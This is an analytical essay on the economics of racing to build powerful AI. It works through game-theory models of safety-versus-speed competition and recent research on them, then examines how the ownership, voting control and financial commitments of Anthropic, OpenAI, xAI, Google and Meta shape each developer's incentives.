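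More recent evidence is harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US interest rates fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, especially when forecasters took the release as a sign of faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi think investors may be taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously. But expecting either extinction or extreme abundance should push rates up, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes, so the fall is no sign that investors fear extinction. Rates might have fallen because people expect AI to threaten their jobs and want to save more.

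Share prices respond better to dangers that investors would survive, such as the lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation that can follow an accident. Anthropic's filing describes its dangers largely in these terms. In a passage that Boston 25 News quotes, the company warns that models could develop faster than its safety measures, which could harm its business. An accident that killed nobody but led to strict new laws could therefore lower a developer's share price more than a real increase in the chance of extinction would.

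## When rivals compete for one prize and share the danger

A developer who would die in a catastrophe has a reason to hold back, but only if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. If a rival is going to launch an equally dangerous model anyway, a developer who holds back gives up the profits and still faces the danger. This danger is a *common hazard*, meaning that it strikes every developer, no matter which of them caused it.

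### A game with two companies

Two companies have each built a powerful model that needs more testing. The first to launch wins a prize of 100. Launching now brings a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each company loses 200, counting everything its owners care about, including their own lives. If both launch now, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first launch is dangerous. If both finish testing, the danger disappears and each has an even chance of the prize.

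A company with no rival would wait, because waiting would bring it the whole prize of 100, while launching would bring an average of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. With a rival, the average results are as follows.

| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 50, B: 50 | A: −20, B: 70 |
| A launches | A: 70, B: −20 | A: 25, B: 25 |

If B waits, A gets 70 by launching and 50 by waiting. If B launches, A gets 25 by launching and loses 20 by waiting. A therefore launches regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, each ends up with 25, although each would get 50 if both waited.

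A worse catastrophe changes the game. These are the results if it would cost each company 1,000.

| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 50, B: 50 | A: −100, B: −10 |
| A launches | A: −10, B: −100 | A: −55, B: −55 |

If a company trusts its rival to wait, it now does better by waiting too, as it would with any loss above 400. But if the rival is certain to launch, launching is still better by 45, however large the loss, because the company faces the loss either way. The game now has two *equilibria*, or outcomes in which neither company gains by changing only its own choice. Both companies wait in one and launch in the other.

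A company that isn't sure what its rival will do should launch if it thinks the rival is more than 57 percent likely to launch. If the loss were 10,000, the threshold would be about 96 percent. A larger catastrophe therefore makes companies more cautious, except when they are almost certain that their rival will launch.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the prisoner's dilemma central to the case for racing, but disputes that it describes the real situation. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the gains, and that racing by one side makes its opponents more likely to race. In the second table, a company that announced it was racing could push its rival past the 57 percent mark and cause the launch it feared.

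The results also depend on the assumption that only the first launch is dangerous. If a second launch added its own 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be 19 percent. With a loss of 1,000, a company facing a rival that was certain to launch would lose about 150 on average by launching too and 100 by waiting, so it would wait. It would do the same for any loss above 450. A rival's launch removes the reason for caution only if the company's own launch would add little to the danger.

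### Trading safety for speed

Real developers also choose how much care to take before they launch. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) was an early model of this choice and the starting point for much of the later work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a model in which safety work slows a team down and the team with the best combination of ability and speed wins. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster, which would destroy all of the AI's value.

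Each team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 0.5 and a rival's AI would be 90 percent safe, losing to that rival is worth 0.45, so the team would rather win with an AI that was only 50 percent safe, which is worth 0.5. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so the team would rather win with almost any chance of survival than lose to a perfectly safe rival. Each team's cuts to safety also give the others a reason to cut theirs.

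In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays them. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one reaches AGI. When the same total resources are spread among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

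The two-company game helps show why the number of companies matters. If five companies launch and the loss is 200, each has a one in five chance of being first, so launching is worth 90 ÷ 5 − 20 = −2 to each. A company that stays out while the others launch expects to lose 20, so all five launch.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, crowding also makes the winner's AI less safe. If crowding raised the danger in the game to 40 percent, even the winner would lose 20 on average, but a company that stayed out would lose 80. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that because firms suffer the catastrophe either way, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

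In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It makes AGI safer if there are few enough firms for AGI to be worth reaching, and more dangerous if there are too many. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing itself to slower, safer development if its rivals believe the commitment, because they should then slow down too. This could explain why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds everyone would spare each company from choosing between safety and keeping up.

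### A loss that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker result by asking when two players, such as rival states, would launch an AI that gives the winner everything. Let *V* be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, *I* the cost of launching and *D* the loss to each player from a catastrophe. The player who launches first expects

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

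and the other expects

−(1 − π)*D*.

Both expressions contain the same expected loss, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, whatever the value of *D*.

For example, suppose launching costs 9 and the AI is 90 percent safe. The table gives the smallest prize that would justify a launch from three points of view.

| Loss to each player | To get ahead of the rival | To gain on average | For both players together to gain |
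|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 121 | 232 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,121 | 2,232 |

If the prize is worth 50, a player launches even though it expects a net loss. The paper calls the range between the first two figures the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range without making anyone more cautious. The paper also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, since the winner would still take everything.

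The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, because its rival fears retaliation. It therefore weighs a strike against survival, so the worse the destruction, the larger the prize it needs to justify striking. With the numbers in the table, it would need a prize of 121 or 1,121 instead of 10.

A player who believes it is safer than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI would be 90 percent safe and the rival's 85 percent, it expects going first to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, that reduces the expected loss by 50. This is more than the cost of launching, so the player would launch even if the prize were worth nothing. The more a player fears a catastrophe, the stronger this reason is. Two rivals can both reason this way, although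 at least one must be wrong about who is safer.

### When danger stops a race

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favor a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes coordination so hard.

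In their model, two firms develop a technology until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The more advanced the leading firm's technology, the greater the danger of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2 percent if its rival had stopped. If that month carried a 1 percent chance of disaster, the firm would continue. Once the chance reached 2 percent, a firm whose rival had stopped would stop too. Either firm can then end the race by stopping first, because it knows the other will see this and follow. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm will go beyond this point, as long as each sees at once when the other stops and knows the other is rational.

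This is only limited reassurance, since a danger of 2 percent a month amounts to more than 20 percent over a year. The firms stop when the danger outweighs their own extra profits, which may be long after everyone else wants them to stop.

If a firm finds out only after a delay that its rival has stopped, stopping becomes less attractive, because the rival may go on developing and adding to the danger in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, one equilibrium is for both firms to race until disaster strikes. With a shorter delay, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has.

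Whether the firms stop also depends on trust. If both think it likely enough that their rival is the kind that never stops, whatever the danger, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Better monitoring can do harm at first here, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. This can tempt a firm to wait when it would otherwise have stopped immediately. Very fast monitoring removes this temptation.

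In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms change speed at any time and resume after a pause. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research. As in their other model, a disaster ends both firms' profits.

Suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both firms developed at full speed, and by 5 percent if both kept to the pace of safety research. The firms would then jointly prefer the slower pace if racing carried a danger of more than 5 percent a year, but each might still gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only outcome when the danger is low, that either racing or restraint can last when it is intermediate, and that only restraint can last when it is high. Restraint can last because a firm that pulls ahead prompts its rival to race to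 catch up, so it gains only a temporary lead while both firms face more danger. These findings cover strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. If firms can also respond to past moves, high danger still rules out endless racing, and low danger still leads to it under an extra condition on how firms value future profits.

Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but it doesn't rule out a race even when it moves almost as fast as the firms can. Secrecy makes a race more likely, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. AI companies have internal models they have not yet released.

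### Why the models disagree

*Strategic Preemption* and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* both assume that a disaster would ruin both sides. They differ on whether the shared danger restrains anyone because they make different assumptions about what happens when a player waits.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the rival will launch, so a company can choose only whether to go first or second and cannot prevent a launch by holding back. In the two-company game, this is like considering only the column in which B launches, where the size of the loss makes no difference. The paper acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that both sides can keep to safe development if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the advantage of being first. It attributes the difference to the fact that their players are deciding whether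 to start a race, while its own are already in one and assume that the rival will rush.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too, so waiting reduces the danger. The rival can respond this way because a lead builds up gradually and brings in somewhat higher profits, whereas in *Strategic Preemption* a single launch decides the outcome.

Which model fits AI better therefore depends on how quickly a lead becomes permanent and how quickly rivals notice it. If a two-month lead were enough for lasting dominance and rivals took three months to discover it, their response would come too late to deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption* similarly argues that monitoring would let a player take its time over safety if it proved a rival was years from success, but could make the player launch at once if it proved the rival was about to succeed.

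### How much of the haste comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition might speed up development. The modeled period begins when AI can do the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes. When the labs race, they complete the period in 18 months. If a common rule required them all to spend the same share, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months.

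Delay reduces the danger by giving safety research more time. But each month of delay lowers a racing lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent: 0.25 percent because the payoff comes later, and 2.5 percent because the lab is less likely to win. The lab also bears only a third of the losses its speed causes, and the other two labs bear the rest. So it will accept another month's delay only if slowing all three labs by a month would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Under a rule that binds all three labs, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, because the labs count all their losses and no lab's chance of winning changes.

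Gan also considers what would happen if only one of these two differences were removed.

| | Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the losses it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Arriving early does not help win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
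| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But if each lab already counted all the losses it caused, the chance would be 33 percent, and removing the contest would account for only 39 percent of the full improvement. The contest's share depends on whether it is removed before or after the uncounted losses are corrected, because the two causes strengthen each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the losses gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the difference and the uncounted losses explain 35 percent.

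The uncounted losses matter more when the starting danger is lower. If racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest would account for 69 percent of the difference when removed first, 20 percent when removed second, and 44 percent on average.

One lab can achieve only part of this by itself. If it slowed to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about the effect of one company's restraint. In Gan's model, however, rivals may speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with their other potential gains.

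Labs that feel safer race faster, which would offset part of the benefit of requiring more safety work. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 about safety controls, to have little effect on speed. If all labs published every advance immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the common rule's pace. In practice, publication would be delayed and would also help foreign rivals.

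These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent danger come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research. That required a strong contest, so the model isn't independent evidence that the real contest is strong. The common rule is the best one for the labs but not necessarily for society, because it leaves out everything that customers and the public would gain or lose.

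### When the danger is the company's own

A *private risk* falls only on the company that takes it. It can restrain a company even when a rival launches, because the company can avoid the risk by waiting. Suppose that in the two-company game, a failed launch made the company that launched first lose 1,000 and the other lose nothing. A company whose rival was certain to launch would lose an average of 5 by launching too and nothing by waiting, so it would wait. If the same loss fell on both companies, it would launch.

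In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a private risk. They paired 338 participants online, each playing a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a one in five chance of ending after each round.

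The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but could then suffer a setback that wiped out the prize and everything else they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions. The loser got no prize but kept any earlier earnings.

Losing could therefore be the better choice. The table covers a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, against a rival who always chooses unsafe development. It compares matching the rival in every round with choosing safe development only in the first, which means finishing half a step behind. The last column shows what would happen if a single setback wiped out both players' earnings.

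| Strategy | Average earnings with private risk | Average earnings with a common hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Match the rival and share the prize | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Fall behind and lose the race | 16.6 | 1.7 |

The player does better by letting the rival win when the risk is private, but by racing when the danger is shared, because then the loser's earnings are at risk too.

The participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected less of it at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no significant difference. A separate test of participants' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and when they were falling behind. These two findings are more tentative, because the researchers looked for these patterns only after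 their original predictions had failed, and the design cannot show that one player's move caused the next.

In this experiment, a setback hurt only the participant who had it, so the results do not show how people would behave if a rival's mistake could ruin them too. But the results suggest that companies may not wait even when waiting would protect them.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game against each other. Over the first five rounds, the human participants had chosen unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The seven AI models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Each model tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while the humans varied much more. When the researchers sorted the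 games into eleven common patterns, the humans had used all eleven and Claude Opus 5 only two.

A low rate of unsafe choices doesn't show that a model understood the danger and decided to avoid it. Pham and colleagues tested how well another, smaller model understood the game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. In a separate test, giving a model correct calculations of each choice's immediate effects raised its rate of unsafe choices from 52 to 61 percent.

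## Who owns and controls the AI developers

A small number of people decide whether a developer waits or races, and their stakes differ greatly from one company to the next.

| Developer | Who has formal control | Their financial stake | What they would keep if the AI business failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, and a trust that elects most of the board | About $20 billion of shares per founder, none for the trustees | Cash from share sales and other savings |
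| OpenAI | A foundation that appoints the board | About a quarter of the company in 2025 | Its other assets |
| xAI | Elon Musk | A large holding in xAI's parent, SpaceX | Rockets, satellites and Tesla shares |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet | Search, advertising and cloud computing |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About an eighth of the company | Its social networks |

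### The Anthropic founders' shares

Anthropic's founders own almost equal stakes. According to Financial Express, each had between 240 and 245 million shares before the company listed on November 19, 2026, counting some options and promised shares. Each sold 3,378,378 of them at the offer price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026), for about $280 million before tax and fees.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, kept about 237 million shares, worth $19.7 billion at the same price. He took out $1.42 for every $100 he left in. His pay matters little compared with his stake. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* puts his 2025 pay at nearly $18 million, most of it in shares and options, while a 1 percent change in the share price changes the value of his stake by $197 million.

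Options make up less than 1 percent of each founder's holding, so the founders lose almost exactly as much from a fall in the share price as they gain from an equal rise. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, has about 9.5 million shares by the same count, but 98 percent of them are options. He joined in April 2024, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its present value. If his strike prices were set around then, he gains and loses from his options much as he would from shares, because the share price would have to lose most of its value before the options protected him from further losses.

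The founders cannot sell their remaining shares at once. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) describes a ban on sales that lasts 180 days for most holders and longer for the largest, with exceptions that take effect in stages. Directors, officers and some employees could sell a little from the first day of trading, and the founders may sell a portion after the company reports its first-quarter results. While it lasts, such a ban makes it harder to profit from a risky release by selling before the damage becomes known.

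### What a failed gamble would cost them

The release example shows how these figures could affect Amodei's decisions. Suppose he has logarithmic utility and no savings except the $280 million. The release has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, which would raise the value of his shares by half, but an accident would make them worthless.

The founders have also pledged to give 80 percent of their personal Anthropic equity to charity. The table shows a founder's position in two cases. In the first, he expects to keep all his remaining shares. In the second, he expects to keep a fifth of them and ignores what the charities receive.

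| | Wait | Release succeeds | Accident | Certain sum as good as releasing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all his shares | $20.0 billion | $29.8 billion | $0.28 billion | $18.7 billion | Wait |
| Keeps a fifth of his shares | $4.2 billion | $6.2 billion | $0.28 billion | $4.5 billion | Release |

The pledge makes him more willing to release because it raises his cash from 1.4 percent of his personal stake to 7 percent. Even without the pledge, a second sale of about the same size would bring him close to preferring to release. These results are sensitive to the assumptions, and he would wait if he also gave away four-fifths of the cash. The more cautious founder considered earlier, who needed outside wealth of 43 for every 100 in the company, would wait in both rows.

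Amodei presumably cares what happens to the money he gives away. This could make him less averse to risk than a selfish founder, because a second billion dollars adds little to a rich person's comfort but may buy almost as many vaccines or malaria nets as the first.

The pledge favors caution when a founder's own life is at risk, because it reduces what the founder can gain personally from endangering everyone, while the founder still has the same life to lose. Suppose a founder values their own life at $1 billion, and a release would raise the share price by 1 percent. A selfish founder who kept the whole gain of $197 million would accept a risk of death of about 16 percent. One who kept a fifth of it would accept about 4 percent.

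Amodei can already vote 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds. The shares are worth about $384 million at the offer price, but he has no claim to the money. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that another 5 percent of the company's shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. That fund will be richer if the company prospers, so its beneficiaries will also have an interest in the company's success.

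### The founders' votes and the Trust

The founders will have far more votes than their shares alone would give them. They are members of Founder LLC, which holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote. They decide how to vote this share by majority, with one vote each. If they cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's.

Each founder's ordinary shares carry a further 1.6 percent of the vote, which brings the seven founders' combined total to about 61 percent. Based on the company's value at the offer price, as reported in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026), the seven own about 9 percent of the company, or less than 2 percent after their gifts to charity. If an accident destroyed the company, its other owners would together lose about ten times as much as the founders.

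The founders' control still depends partly on their financial stake. According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by selling too many shares, as well as by leaving, dying or being removed for cause. Founders therefore cannot sell all their shares and keep making decisions at other shareholders' expense. The special share begins to weaken only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain.

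The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Founder LLC and the ordinary shareholders elect the other three, two of whom are chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to work through the directors, whom they can replace.

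The founders' special share was a late addition. In the first draft of the prospectus, the only special power over the company was the Trust's right to elect most of the board. The share takes more influence from outside investors than from the Trust, because it lets the founders decide matters on which investors would otherwise have had the majority. Under the diversification model, founders with nearly all their wealth in Anthropic should be more careful with the company than investors with many other holdings would have been.

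The founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, according to thezvi's close reading of the prospectus. Employees other than the founders will vote on this and a few other matters through a class of shares whose votes are almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. People with a financial interest in the company could therefore act together to overrule the trustees, who have none, though the employees with the most votes would be those who had pledged the most to charity.

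Unlike the trustees, the directors have a financial interest in the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. At the offer price, Narasimhan's shares are worth about $14.6 million and Liddell's about $0.8 million. Liddell and his wife also expressed interest in buying up to $3 million more. These stakes are small compared with the founders', but both committee members would lose money if the share price fell.

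### Partners that are also rivals and suppliers

Amazon owns almost 15 percent of Anthropic and Google almost 14 percent, according to Under30CEO's *Anthropic IPO Prices Above Range in a Record Offering*. Each stake is worth more than $200 billion at the offer price. No venture capital firm owns more than 5 percent. Alongside the listing, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of stock to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies. Those shares carry no vote on ordinary matters while these companies hold them.

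Google competes with Anthropic, so owning a stake in it could weaken Google's reason to race. In the two-company game with a loss of 200, suppose one company owns 14 percent of the other. If both wait, the owner can expect 57 instead of 50, since it receives part of the prize even when the other company wins. But it could still get 70 by launching first. If its rival waited, the owner would do better by waiting too only if its stake exceeded 40 percent.

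Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell computing to Anthropic. Thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's. These partners therefore earn money from Anthropic's growth both as investors and as suppliers, and their income as suppliers does not depend on whether Anthropic ever makes a profit. Musk also has a financial interest in Anthropic's spending, although it is a competitor, because it rents computing from SpaceX's AI business.

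### Why the commitments can act like debt

The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments excludes arrangements without a fixed price, which could add $150 billion to $175 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that more than $70 billion of the commitments falls due within a year, more than $450 billion by 2030 and a further $450 billion by 2045.

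Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, and it owes the money "regardless of actual usage". The contracts resemble a loan in that the company must pay a fixed amount whether or not its models sell, and its shareholders keep whatever remains.

The payments are large compared with current sales. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the next twelve months. Paying $450 billion evenly over the four years to 2030 would take about $112 billion a year. Anthropic has time to increase its revenue. The cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June and the proceeds of its listing total about $249 billion before fees, more than half of the $450 billion.

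Fixed payments make delay expensive. Anthropic's commitments for the next year average nearly $6 billion a month, so a three-month delay to a new model would leave it paying about $17 billion for computing without the revenue it expected from that model. In the release example, suppose this lowers the value of a company that waits from 100 to 80. Its owners would then prefer to release as long as the chance of an accident was below 47 percent instead of 33 percent, although the model would be just as dangerous to outsiders.

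A purchase contract differs somewhat from a loan because the company receives computing in return for its payments. Anthropic could use that computing to serve existing customers or study a model's safety during a delay. If Anthropic stopped paying, the supplier could rent the machines to someone else. This would protect the supplier least if demand for AI had fallen everywhere, because many companies would be trying to rent out machines at once.

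The commitments also currently give shareholders little reason to gamble at the suppliers' expense, because their shares are worth $1.5 trillion and they would lose a great deal before the suppliers lost anything. That would change if Anthropic's value fell far enough for shareholders to doubt that it could pay. Its lenders already see some danger, since thezvi reports that its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade.

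Lenders and suppliers would normally resist such a gamble, but Amazon and Google might resist less because each would receive about a seventh of the shareholders' gain if it succeeded. That would make up for some of the risk to their contracts.

### OpenAI after the profit caps

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a business, controlled by the nonprofit, that could pay returns to investors and employees. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

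Capping profits should make a dangerous gamble with a small chance of success less attractive, but the legal scholar Weiss points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that it can also make investors less patient. Investors whose gains are capped are less willing to give up value today for a larger but uncertain reward later, and strict safety standards may require that sacrifice.

Suppose, for example, that a company can either launch now and be worth 100 for certain, or work on safety for two more years and be worth either 60 or 180, with equal chances. The second option is worth 120 on average. But if the investors' returns stop at 110, it is worth only 85 to them, so they would rather launch now. In the release example, the same ceiling would make them more careful, because releasing would be worth 0.9 × 110 = 99 to them, less than the 100 from waiting. A ceiling discourages the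 option with the more uncertain payoff, which is not always the dangerous one.

The caps also gave the nonprofit a claim that behaved like an option with a very high strike price. As a simplified example, suppose the company is worth 100 and its investors can receive 300 in all before anything goes to the nonprofit. The nonprofit gets nothing if the company stays at 100, but a gamble with a 10 percent chance of making the company worth 1,000 and a 90 percent chance of destroying it would be worth 70 to the nonprofit on average. The nonprofit's directors, however, had a charitable duty and did not own the claim themselves.

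OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. An earlier version of the plan would also have taken control from the nonprofit. Weiss describes a public letter, signed by three Nobel laureates among others, that urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. It received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent, while employees and other investors held the rest. Later fundraising has reduced both percentages.

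The Foundation owns about a quarter of the shares, so it bears about a quarter of any fall in the company's value. The gamble in the last example would no longer appeal to it, because its shares would be worth 26 on average with or without it. The Foundation still has some of its old option, because it can receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors deciding a question of safety or security must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

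Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in the company, and he received none in its reorganization. His direct returns are therefore close to independent of the risks OpenAI takes. His indirect returns are not, because he became rich by investing in other technology companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. Reddit, for example, sells OpenAI access to its users' posts. Altman and Amodei lead direct competitors, although Amodei has almost $20 billion of shares in Anthropic and Altman has none in OpenAI. This comparison can't show how either would behave with the other's stake, but it suggests that people have reasons to race besides money.

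Business Today reports that Altman said OpenAI delayed its planned 2026 share listing to address safety concerns. A listing would let employees and investors sell their shares more easily, so until then, more of their wealth depends on what OpenAI does.

### Musk and xAI

SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX listed its shares in June. According to The Straits Times, the listing concentrated power in Musk, while Anthropic's plan spreads power among seven founders.

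The deal valued the AI business at a fifth of the combined company. If only that business became worthless, Musk would still have his share of the rocket and satellite businesses and his stake in the carmaker Tesla. He is therefore much more like the founder with large outside savings than the one with everything in one company. Under the diversification model, he should treat a gamble with xAI almost as a risk-neutral owner would.

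Musk's pay at Tesla also includes rewards that work like options. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved an award of up to about 424 million shares, roughly 12 percent of the company. He earns it in twelve parts as Tesla's market value passes thresholds from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion and the company meets profit and product targets, including a million robots. Tesla was worth less than $2 trillion at the time of the vote, so Musk had earned none of the award and a fall in the company's value could not reduce it.

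His ordinary shares restrain him more. At the time of the vote, he owned about as many Tesla shares as the award could give him. In the earlier example with a 40 percent chance of an accident, an executive preferred to release if he had one option for every share, but preferred to wait if he had one for every four. An award of this size could therefore change a decision about a very large gamble.

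### Google and Meta

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, have a little over half the votes in Alphabet through shares that carry ten votes each. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Page and Brin can outvote him at Alphabet, its parent company. The value of Alphabet's shares depends on advertising, YouTube and cloud computing as well as AI.

In the release example, a parent company's other businesses can make its owner either more or less willing to take the risk. Suppose the AI business is worth 100 and the rest of the company 900. If an accident would destroy only the AI business, the company would fall from 1,000 to 900. An owner with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would accept that risk, but would refuse it if the AI business were all they had. If the accident's victims could claim their losses of 1,000 from the whole company, the owner would lose the other 900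 too and would refuse the risk.

The assets that victims can claim matter more than how many businesses the parent company owns. If a separate subsidiary releases the model, limited liability may protect the parent as well as its shareholders. Courts can sometimes set this protection aside, but they rarely do. Unlike a start-up, a parent may also hurry because it fears that a competitor's AI will replace its existing products. If waiting would cost Google 60 in lost search advertising, it would prefer to release the model even if it gained nothing else from it.

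In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. Shareholders had raised such issues for years, but the company resisted them. Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta, so his share of the full amount would be a little over $2 billion. But he has about 60 percent of the votes, so the shareholders who bear the rest could not make him change course.

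Zuckerberg may soon be able to reduce his part of such losses without giving up control. The Legal 500 reports that Meta plans to give shareholders one new non-voting share for each share they hold, effective January 19, 2027. A shareholder has challenged the plan in court. If it goes ahead, Zuckerberg could halve his financial stake by selling all his new shares and still keep all his votes. Anthropic's founders could lose their special votes if they tried something similar.

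### Whether separating control from returns reduces risk

Anthropic argues that people who do not answer to ordinary investors can put safety ahead of profit, and warns in its prospectus that this may cost shareholders money. According to The Straits Times, the company gives two examples of restraint: limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and choosing not to build image and video generators. The second is weak evidence of restraint, since a company short of computing power might make the same choice in order to concentrate on products that sell better.

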